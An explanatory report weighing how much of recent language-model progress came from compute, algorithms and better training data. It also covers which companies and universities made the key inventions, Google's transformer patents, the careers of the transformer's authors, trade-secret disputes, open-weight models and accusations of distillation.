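In Mertens and colleagues' regression, compute accounts for 32 percent of the variation in scores among all 809 models, 88 percent of GPT-4.5's score, and about 116 percent of its improvement over Llama 2. The last figure exceeds 100 percent because compute's estimated contribution, 2.9, is larger than the total improvement, 2.5. The percentages are consistent because they measure different things, but someone arguing about credit could quote whichever suited them.

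Innovations whose benefit depends on scale cause a worse problem. Suppose a new design makes compute 10 times as effective on a small budget and 100 times as effective on a budget 1,000 times larger. A developer who moves from the old design on the small budget to the new design on the larger one gains a factor of 100,000, or five orders of magnitude, measured in the compute the old design would have needed.

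| Order of events | Credit to compute | Credit to the design |
|---|---|---|
| New design, then larger budget | 4 steps, 80% | 1 step, 20% |
| Larger budget, then new design | 3 steps, 60% | 2 steps, 40% |
| Average of the two (Shapley value) | 3.5 steps, 70% | 1.5 steps, 30% |

One of the five steps exists only because the developer had both the compute and the algorithm. The Shapley value splits that step equally between them, which is a convention for sharing credit and not a measurement. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues think, a good part of the progress since 2017 also depended on having both. They suggest that much of what earlier studies counted as steady algorithmic progress was a few inventions becoming more valuable as compute budgets grew.

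Whether a series of models shows any progress can depend on what it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of mixture-of-experts transformers with no new inventions between them, each identical in design and trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but shows no growth relative to dense transformers because it stays at a constant factor of two.

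Davidson thinks this matters less inside AI companies, because he guesses that they compare each new method with one only a few months old, and compute doesn't grow enough in that time to distort the result much. His argument is about forecasts of how fast AI could improve its own algorithms, and he asks companies to publish the data that would test it. The distortion is much larger in the historical comparison, which is between a 2012 network and a 2023 one.

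The same published inventions helped developers who already had a lot of compute far more than those who had little. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a compute budget within reach of a student, the total algorithmic gain was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give in a decade. For developers with the largest budgets, the gain was in the thousands.

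### The contribution of better text

None of these three studies directly measured the effect of better training text. Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took one publicly known training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained models on different combinations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The collections ranged from about nine billion tokens of web pages recommended by Reddit users to far larger ones filtered with trained classifiers.

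A model's loss depends on the text it has learned from, so the comparison used ten fairly easy tests instead of loss. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data was worth a factor of 12.0 and better models a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so better models gave about the same benefit on old text as on new.

The small gain from models fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that changes to the transformer after 2017 did little for efficiency. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the biggest change, the adoption of the transformer. Together the two gains come to a factor of about 44 in six years. If the compute needed had halved every eight months, the factor would have been 512. This is further evidence that progress at small scales was slower than the regression estimate.

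Patel and Han caution that work on models still mattered. Much of it went into preventing failures in very large training runs, where numbers can grow out of control or memory can run out. It may save no compute on a small model, but large runs are impossible without it. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, since large ones have room for mediocre text too. Even so, a factor of 12 is big enough that the people who collected and cleaned the text should get some of the credit usually given to inventors and computers.

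### The falling price of a given score

Prices offer another measure of efficiency, based on the cost of running a model rather than training it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

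The price fell fastest in mathematics, by 16- to 19-fold a year, and more slowly in games, by 7- to 10-fold. The decline also slows over time, from 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

That explanation is a reason not to treat the 13-fold figure as a measure of algorithmic progress. Better algorithms lower prices, but so do cheaper chips, competition and companies' willingness to sell at a loss. A small model may also be cheap to run because its developer used more compute to train it, or trained it on a larger model's answers.

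The estimated fall in prices also depends heavily on the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted 21,024 posted prices for model quality and found that they fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. That estimate is unstable, since leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed it by 0.49 log points. Epoch AI tracked the lowest price for reaching a given score, which naturally falls faster than prices across the market. Zhu also found that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use many more tokens.

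### Reinforcement learning and the jump of 2026

Ho, Gundlach and Mertens say little in their studies about reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since late 2024. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example from figures that OpenAI released. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss after pre-training, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

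The gains from training models to reason at length before answering can't be credited to algorithms alone, because the method also uses a great deal of compute, both in training and when the model answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around when developers increased both kinds of compute and models began to write out their reasoning. These changes came within a few months of one another, so it isn't possible to tell from the trend how much each contributed. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which was based on programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools.

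Progress in pre-training has sped up as well. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's scaling-law study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply. He noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not capture what reinforcement learning adds.

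People have used both compute and algorithms to explain OpenAI's jump. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks more efficient use of compute is a very large part of the recent acceleration. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and much larger training runs at nearly the same time. If so, this is another case in which compute and algorithms improved together. To separate their effects, OpenAI would need to disclose the compute used for each model and train one with its 2024 methods and 2026 compute.

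## Whether the key inventions needed large compute, and who made them

Inventing an algorithm takes compute too, because researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works. If nobody but the owners of huge clusters could have run those experiments, the owners would deserve part of the credit for the inventions. The transformer and many other early inventions needed only a few chips, but most of the recent ones needed far more.

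### The compute behind 36 inventions

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both are open-weight models whose makers described their training in detail. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours strict limits on AI development, and he wanted to know whether capping compute would also stop algorithms from improving. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it.

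| Innovation | Year | Made by | FLOP in the paper | GPT-3's training run, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits rare words into pieces | 2015 | university, UK | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 35,000 |
| Transformer | 2017 | company, US | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 7,900 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | university, US | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 500 |
| Chinchilla rule for dividing compute | 2022 | company, UK and US | 1.05 × 10²³ | 3 |
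| Multi-token prediction, in which a model predicts several tokens ahead | 2024 | company, US and France | 3.85 × 10²³ | 0.8 |

The figure for the transformer includes the variants the team trained to test individual components. GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP is about 7,900 times 4 × 10¹⁹. The transformer team's own estimates for its main translation models add up to about 5.3 × 10¹⁹, which would make the ratio about 6,000.

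In *AI Transformed*, Shazeer put the price of computation at 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻¹⁸ dollars per operation. At those prices, the experiments in the transformer paper would have cost between $40 and $400, and GPT-3's training run between $300,000 and $3 million. Computation was more expensive in 2017, but the transformer experiments still cost very little compared with the salaries of eight researchers.

About half of the 36 innovations took no more compute than GPT-2's training run, which was on the order of 10²¹ FLOP. About half would have been possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Only about a dozen clearly meet both limits. Nine innovations used almost no compute, mostly because they were new ways of doing the same arithmetic, which researchers can check with a short run. But several of those nine were methods for spreading one model over many chips, so researchers needed many chips to test them.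 Researchers tested one such method, published in 2021, on hardware with the combined speed of about 1,500 A100s, the leading AI chip of the time.

Without those nine, the compute used for a new innovation grew 2.53-fold a year. The computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments nearly doubled annually. The compute used in the largest training runs grew faster, at about fivefold a year. Even so, seven of the eight innovations from 2024 used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, and multi-token prediction used more than GPT-3 did.

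These totals leave out failed and unpublished experiments. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared 140 papers with what their first authors said afterwards. In 46 percent of cases the authors had used more graphics chips than they reported, and in 15 percent fewer. The transformer team wrote that it had tried "countless" variants. Even if its unpublished experiments took nine times as much compute as the published ones, GPT-3 would still have taken nearly 800 times as much as all of them together. Barnett adds that a total like this is a minimum for what researchers used, but they might have needed less, since people with less compute would have been more careful with it.

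He also didn't count the compute that others later used to prove that an innovation works at scale. This is a serious omission for methods that help only large models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concluded that the most important advances tend to depend on compute, and that those it tested did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse. A researcher with a small computer could therefore have had the right idea and discarded it. The transformer's value was easier to recognise because it beat competing models at translation on a single machine.

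Gundlach and colleagues credited two changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, with most of the efficiency gain. The experiments behind the Chinchilla rule took about 2,600 times as much compute as those behind the transformer. A well-equipped university group could have invented the transformer, but hardly any could have done the 400 training runs that DeepMind used to find the Chinchilla rule. Later researchers confirmed the rule with much smaller models, though they already knew what to look for.

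### Google's share of the inventions

*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) has the best count of inventions by company, though it stops in mid-2023. It took the ten publicly documented language models with the most training compute and recorded which of 26 innovations each one used.

| Company | Innovations | Times adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Google, without DeepMind | 14 | 55 |
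| OpenAI | 5 | 19 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 |

In total, developers adopted Google's innovations about three times as often as OpenAI's. They adopted the average innovation from each of the three companies about four times, so Google led because it had more innovations.

Cottier and colleagues urged "particular caution" with these numbers because what counts as one innovation is somewhat arbitrary. The transformer paper supplies three of Google's 14 entries. Another of the 14, layer normalisation, came from a paper with mostly University of Toronto authors. Meta and Google got credit for using their own methods, but OpenAI did not, because none of the ten models was OpenAI's. The count also leaves out inventions made only at universities, such as Adam, a widely used optimiser.

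Noam Shazeer wrote or co-wrote the papers behind nine of Google's 14 entries. Much of Google's apparent strength therefore came from one employee and his collaborators.

Nobody appears to have published a later count by company. Barnett's catalogue comes closest, as it gives the sector and country behind each innovation. DeepSeek made five of the eight innovations it lists from 2024, whereas Cottier and colleagues had found Chinese companies well behind American ones a year earlier. But the catalogue may overstate DeepSeek's share, because DeepSeek-V3 is one of Barnett's two models and he warns that developers tend to cite their own work.

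Companies made 29 of his 36 innovations and universities seven. Sorting them by compute gives a more interesting result.

| Compute in the paper | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 8 |
| Up to 10²¹ FLOP | 5 | 4 |
| More than 10²¹ FLOP | 1 | 17 |

Universities did as well as companies on inventions that took a small amount of training. They made almost none of the inventions that needed more compute. They also made only one of the nine that used almost no compute, though many of those nine needed a cluster to test. The numbers are small, and some teams counted under one sector were mixed. Still, the results suggest that universities fell behind because they lacked machines rather than ideas.

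### How universities lost the large models

University laboratories made about 65 percent of large models in the early 2010s but only about 10 percent by the early 2020s, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024). The paper counts a notable model as large if it was in the top quarter for compute at the time. Teams of only company researchers trained about 81 percent of large models in 2022. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released that year, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one.

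Money was only one reason. A large cluster also needs specialist engineers to run it, and doctoral students usually work alone or in small teams. Besiroglu and colleagues add that some academics would rather study other questions than pursue small gains on a well-explored one.

The divide also runs between universities. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They treated AlexNet's 2012 win as an unexpected shock and used conferences outside AI to estimate how many papers each kind of institution would have published without it. Large technology companies published 44 more papers per AI conference per year than this estimate, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201st to 300th published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301st to 500th published five fewer.

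Ahmed and Wahed attribute this partly to unequal access to compute. Companies also hired professors, and so gained their later ideas and the credit for them. Ahmed and Wahed cite a study that found large companies hired 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018.

Universities still produce more unusual work than companies, by one measure. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, scored papers by how rarely other papers cite the same combinations of earlier work. In 2020 the median score for academic teams was 2.8 times that for company teams. But company papers from 2015 were 74 percent more likely to be among the most cited, and in 2022 companies produced 25 leading models while universities produced two. Working with academics did not make company teams' papers more novel.

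An unusual list of references is weak evidence of invention. A paper can draw on distant fields and have no influence, and a very important paper may cite only its obvious predecessors. The measure fits the idea that academics explore and companies develop, but it can't show that the academics' ideas were used in the large models.

Universities have also kept working on language models. Hao and colleagues collected about 6,500 papers from 2022 to 2024, most of them accepted at conferences, and found that academics led 4,851 and company researchers led 1,425. The median accepted paper used four graphics chips. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) found that companies dominated the early research but that universities, several of them Chinese, led in number of papers in 2024.

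### Public money and the builders of tools

Governments paid for much of the academic research. Among papers that Hao and colleagues could classify by type of funding, 85.5 percent had government money and 29.3 percent had company money. But only about 15 percent of papers gave funding details, and researchers with public grants usually have to acknowledge them, so the true government share is probably lower.

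Public money has occasionally paid for large training runs too. French research agencies provided €3 million for BLOOM, an open model that volunteers and academics trained on a French supercomputer. An academic-led team trained ProtT5-XXL, a protein model, using machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. It was the largest model of its kind from an academic-led team, but its training used less than 1 percent as much compute as that of the largest company model.

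Toolmakers made large-scale training practical for people who had not invented the techniques. Nine of the 36 innovations Barnett lists are ways to spread training over many chips, and companies made eight of them. Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, found that most of the GPT-3-like models he studied, including Meta's, used NVIDIA's published training code, Megatron-LM. Most of those developers also used DeepSpeed, a similar tool from Microsoft. A graduate student who had recreated GPT-2 said that with NVIDIA's code and enough money, "a high school student could do it."

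NVIDIA had a good reason to give the code away, because anyone who used it was likely to need NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA made all ten of the most common chips in the papers that Hao and colleagues analysed. Some of the tools are also older than the models. DeepSeek-V3's developers used a way of dividing work within a graphics chip that university researchers had published in 2014, three years before the transformer.

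### How long others would have taken

Suppose OpenAI had never trained GPT-3. Cottier estimated when researchers would otherwise have expected a model like it, by combining three figures. The average growth of training compute pointed to June 2022, 25 months after the real date. But language models often used about ten times the average, and allowing for that cut the gap to two months. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory thought that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. Cottier gave these figures weights of 30, 50 and 20 percent:

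0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months.

He put the 90 percent confidence interval at 5 to 17 months and said it should probably be wider. The inputs range from 2 to 25 months, so the answer depends heavily on how they are weighted. He thought OpenAI was first mainly because it was willing to spend the money, particularly compared with Google.

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* dates DeepMind's Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, to December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3's results. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues there began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". The two companies' work was nearly simultaneous but not fully independent, because Irving could have brought ideas from OpenAI to DeepMind.

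Cottier guessed that knowing about GPT-3 saved DeepMind and Google six months, with a range of one to 18 months. A senior member of OpenAI said the company had held back the paper for months, so its lead was longer than the publication dates suggest. If OpenAI had not acted, a delay of six months to two years seems plausible.

TeamDay's *John Schulman* quotes Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that "with full hindsight" a few people could, in 2018 or 2019, have matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. If he is right, even OpenAI, which was ahead of its rivals, could have moved much faster, and a lack of knowledge held everyone back more than a lack of hardware did.

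No comparable estimate exists for the transformer, but other researchers already had most of its parts. Besides Google's 2016 work on attention, *LLM History Series* lists two papers on self-attention, from 2016 and 2017, that the transformer team knew, both of which still used LSTMs. ByteNet and ConvS2S had removed recurrence but used convolution. Somebody still had to combine self-attention with a design that had no recurrence. The field had gone from Bahdanau's attention to the transformer in less than three years, so it seems plausible that without this team the transformer would have come one or two years later, though this is a guess.

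The delay before another group invented the transformer could have been longer, because the idea alone may not have been enough. The transformer team credited its second codebase with greatly improving the results. Another group might have tried attention without recurrence, got mediocre translations and given up. In *You Could've Invented Transformers*, Gwern proposes a tutorial that would derive the design step by step from simple word-counting models. Each step would look natural, but the tutorial's author would already know which steps to leave out. No one independently invented the transformer again after 2017, but there was no reason to once the paper was public, so this doesn't prove that nobody else would have found it.

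If the transformer had been invented later, the large training runs would probably have come later too. OpenAI used the design in GPT-1 within a year of its publication, and again in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Cheaper chips would have made up some of the lost time. Companies could also have scaled up LSTMs in the meantime, but the results would have been weaker, so they would have had less reason to pay for a run the size of GPT-3's.

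## Why inventing the transformer did not give Google control of it

OpenAI could build GPT-1 within a year of the transformer's invention because Google had published the design and released working code. Google owned the patent, employed most of the inventors and had far more computers than OpenAI, but it never controlled who used the transformer. Inventors often end up in this position.

### Teece's account of who profits

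The economist David Teece published that explanation in a 1986 paper. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, begins with the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. Godfrey Hounsfield invented it at EMI, a British company that also sold records. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973, lost its market lead within six years and left the business within eight. In 1979, Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize, and another company had to rescue EMI because its scanner business had collapsed.

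Teece's explanation starts with appropriability, which is how far an inventor can keep others from using an invention. Patents protect new chemicals fairly well, but competitors can often get around other patents at modest cost. Secrecy works only if a company can sell its product without revealing the technology behind it. Teece gives Coca-Cola's syrup as an example of tight protection and the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method that anyone who has read about it can use, as an example of loose protection.

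Where protection is loose, timing also matters to the inventor. Companies in a young industry try many designs until one becomes standard, as the Model T did among early cars. Before then, a follower who copies and changes the invention may end up with the standard version. Afterwards, companies compete on price and volume, and they need complementary assets such as factories, distribution and servicing. Any company can rent the generic assets, but the owners of specialised ones can demand much of the profit.

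EMI's scanner required user training and servicing that EMI could not provide. General Electric and a smaller company, Technicare, already sold medical equipment to hospitals, and once the scanner was on the market, they could take it apart and copy its main features.

Teece thought a large company that already controlled the relevant assets would have much less trouble profiting from an invention. Google looked like such a company in 2017, so his account does not obviously predict that Google would lose its lead.

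### The paper, the code and the patent

The transformer was easy to copy because it consisted of a one-line formula and a set of instructions that another laboratory could follow on a single machine. According to The Japan Times (2023), the team spent five months on experiments without realising how important the idea was.

Google also released the team's codebase, tensor2tensor, under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use the code and includes a free licence to any of the contributor's patents that the code would otherwise infringe. A company that wrote its own transformer from scratch would not get this patent licence.

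Google filed its first patent application on the transformer on 23 May 2017, about three weeks before the paper appeared. Patent Leaderboard's *Ashish Teku Vaswani* dates the resulting patent, US 10,452,978, to 22 October 2019. The patent names all eight authors as inventors.

A product infringes a patent claim only if it has every element the claim describes. The patent attorney Andrew Rapacke points out in *What Founders Must Know* that Google's transformer patent requires both an encoder and a decoder. The encoder applies attention to the input, and the decoder uses the results to write the output, as in the 2017 translation model. But GPT models have no encoder and Google's BERT has no decoder, so the two most influential early adaptations of the transformer each lack a part the patent requires.

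Google's later patents come closer to covering GPT. *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), the first of them, keeps the 2017 priority date but claims the decoder. Its main claim covers a network that generates output one step at a time and applies attention to what it has already generated. The claim doesn't mention a separate encoder, but it does require the decoder to receive a representation of each item in the input. A court would have to decide whether a GPT model's handling of its prompt meets that condition.

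Google then applied for a patent on the GPT-style design itself, in Shazeer, Goodrich and colleagues' *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (2020). Rapacke identifies one patent Google obtained on this design, and Patent Leaderboard lists another from 2025. The same seven inventors had published the design in January 2018, in *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, which OpenAI cited when it described GPT-1 five months later.

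This differs slightly from the pattern Teece described. OpenAI, a follower, established the standard version of the transformer, but Google's own researchers had been first to make the modification it used. OpenAI trained the modified transformer on general text and kept enlarging it.

Google does not appear to have sued anyone over these patents. Such lawsuits are rare across the industry. Bloomberg Law's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn't Started* (2026) reports that the US granted more than 32,000 patents in the main class for neural networks and similar systems in 2025, but counts only 53 related lawsuits that year. Its author, a patent litigator, expects more because software lawsuits usually come some years after the products. Google still has time to sue, since the original transformer patent should run until about 2038.

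Google also has reasons not to sue. According to Rapacke, Alphabet, Google's parent company, has 1,083 families of US patents on generative AI, compared with 865 for Microsoft, 821 for IBM and roughly 69 for OpenAI. A suit against OpenAI could lead Microsoft, OpenAI's main early partner, to assert its own patents against Google. A defendant could also challenge the transformer patents by pointing to earlier work. The 2020 patent lists Bahdanau's 2014 paper and several papers on self-attention from 2016 and early 2017.

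Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, called a patent "merely a passport to a journey down the road to enforcement". Google has a patent on the transformer but seems never to have enforced it.

### Why Google held back Meena

Google had a good chatbot almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meena, a transformer with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. People rated whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The average of the two scores was 79 percent for Meena, 86 percent for humans and 56 percent for the best other chatbot tested.

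Google trained Meena for 30 days on 1,024 of its own chips. At full speed, those chips could have performed about 3.3 × 10²³ operations. At a more realistic third of full speed, they would have performed 1.1 × 10²³, about a third of what GPT-3 took. Meena appeared in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. Google had therefore already completed a language-model run not much smaller than GPT-3's, but it was much less willing than OpenAI to let the public use the result.

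Google said at the time that it was not releasing a public demonstration of Meena because such models were difficult to make safe and unbiased. In March 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Meena's main developer, had pressed for a public demonstration and for adding the chatbot to Google's voice assistant. Executives turned them down several times, at least once because the program did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness.

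Concern for its reputation also held Google back. Two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a small startup, CNBC reported. Some people also suspect a commercial motive, since a chatbot that answers a question directly gives users less reason to click on ads. That is plausible, but Google's statements at the time were about safety and accuracy.

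Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the transformer's inventors, said in an Ars Technica interview, reposted by the blog Climateer Investing (2024), that a success like ChatGPT's could have come sooner. He also discussed Google's conservatism. He had seen the company's decisions from inside, but he had left by the time of the interview and was speaking with hindsight.

Google had reason to fear that a chatbot's wrong answers would damage the reputation of its search engine, a risk OpenAI did not face because it had no search engine. When Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, an advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8 percent in a day.

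From October 2019 Google used BERT, a transformer, to interpret about one in ten English-language searches in the United States, though few users would have known it. Techzine's *How Google created the transformer model but lost the AI race* describes the common view of Google as a sleeping giant that did not fully use its invention, a view that is fair for chatbots but not for search.

### What became of the eight authors

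All eight authors eventually left Google, and seven of them helped to found companies.

| Author | Left Google | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | 2017 | co-founded NEAR, which started with AI that writes programs and became a blockchain project |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses |
| Łukasz Kaiser | 2021 | joined OpenAI and worked on its reasoning models |
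| Jakob Uszkoreit | 2021 | co-founded Inceptive, which uses AI to design RNA medicines |
| Ashish Vaswani | 2021 | co-founded Adept, then Essential AI |
| Niki Parmar | 2021 | co-founded the same two companies, then joined Anthropic |
| Noam Shazeer | 2021 and 2026 | co-founded Character.AI, returned to Google, then joined OpenAI |
| Llion Jones | 2023 | co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo |

These careers support Teece's point about complementary assets. The transformer's inventors knew as much about it as anyone, and investors gave several of them hundreds of millions of dollars, but none of their companies makes one of the leading models. Cohere has come closest to competing with the large laboratories, mainly by selling to businesses that want to run models on their own systems. Inceptive and NEAR avoided that competition by working on other problems.

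Adept set out to build agents that operate ordinary software, but Vaswani and Parmar left within about a year. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and several of his colleagues and licensed its technology. Character.AI made a similar deal with Google two months later.

### Noam Shazeer's moves

Shazeer and De Freitas left Google in 2021, after the company declined to release their chatbot. Shazeer had worked there for about two decades. Their startup, Character.AI, let people talk to chatbots that played fictional or historical characters. It opened to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT.

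Character.AI attracted millions of users but had to pay for training its own models. In August 2024 Google made a deal with the company worth $2.7 billion, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*. The deal required Shazeer to return to Google, along with De Freitas and a group of researchers, and gave Google a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology. The startup remained a separate company and said it would make more use of other companies' models.

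Much of the $2.7 billion bought out Character.AI's shareholders, so it is an exaggeration to call the whole sum the price of hiring Shazeer, as people often do. But Google's licence was non-exclusive, so Google could not keep the technology from others, and it already owned the transformer patents with Shazeer's name on them. Google lacked his unwritten knowledge of how to design and train large models. Teece calls this tacit knowledge and notes that it is hard to transfer without the person who has it.

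Character.AI also faced the kind of lawsuit that a cautious company might have feared. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026) reports that Shazeer became a vice president of engineering and a technical co-lead for Gemini, Google's main family of models. On 18 June 2026, less than two years after his return, he announced that he was joining OpenAI. He leads research on model architecture there, according to eWeek. Sam Altman wrote that Shazeer was one of the people he had "most wanted to work with" since OpenAI's beginnings.

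Google changed the leadership of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, that August. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Peter J. Liu, a former Google researcher and one of the inventors on its decoder-only patents, wrote in a since-deleted post that Gemini's leadership had left and that more people would follow. Liu was predicting further departures from outside the company, but the deal had kept Shazeer at Google for only 22 months.

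### Hiring and the limits of trade-secret law

Google could not forbid Shazeer to leave for a competitor, though it could pay him to stay. California, where most leading American AI labs are located, voids most agreements that would stop employees from joining a rival. Employers there can protect specific secrets, such as source code, but can't stop former employees from using their general skills elsewhere.

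Elon Musk's company xAI tried to use this protection against OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI engineers to obtain confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that she found xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI itself, only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time.

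The amended complaint centred on Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who had planned to join OpenAI and whom xAI had sued separately. Lin dismissed it as well on 15 June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets about xAI's chatbot Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed any. She called further amendment "futile" and dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot bring the same claim in that court again.

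Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) notes that the ruling distinguishes asking a new employee to talk about past work from encouraging theft. This may be the most important part of the ruling for the spread of methods, because it means an engineer can explain in general terms what worked at a previous company, and the new employer is fairly safe unless it asks for secrets or knowingly accepts them.

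The law still punishes people who copy a company's secret files. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Those secrets concerned the chips and software in Google's data centres. Google had published the transformer's design but guarded the technology for running it at scale, which is roughly what Teece would advise a company with weak patents to do.

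### Open-weight models

Methods spread faster when a company releases open-weight models, because others can study their design and train them further without paying for the original training run. Google releases some open-weight models under the name Gemma, but keeps its best models closed.

Open-weight models have narrowed the gap with closed ones since 2023. SemiAnalysis, which analyses the chip and AI industries, combined four tests into a score on which the best result of each period is 100. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 39.9 when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Open models closed that gap with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, about 16 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo came out. DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched the next leading model, GPT-4o, seven months after its release.

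Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers of open models may have trained on the public questions or tuned their models for that kind of test.

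A lag of four months leaves a company little time to earn back the cost of a large training run from exclusive abilities alone. It also means a laboratory's secrets don't protect it for long, even if outsiders never learn exactly what they are.

### Distillation and the accusations against Chinese companies

Distillation lets a developer learn from a closed model without seeing its parameters. The developer sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. This takes only an account, whereas EMI's competitors had to buy a scanner and take it apart. Distillation is common, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

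In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. The same month, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security.

The White House repeated the accusation in April, in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander". TechRadar quoted the embassy as saying that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property.

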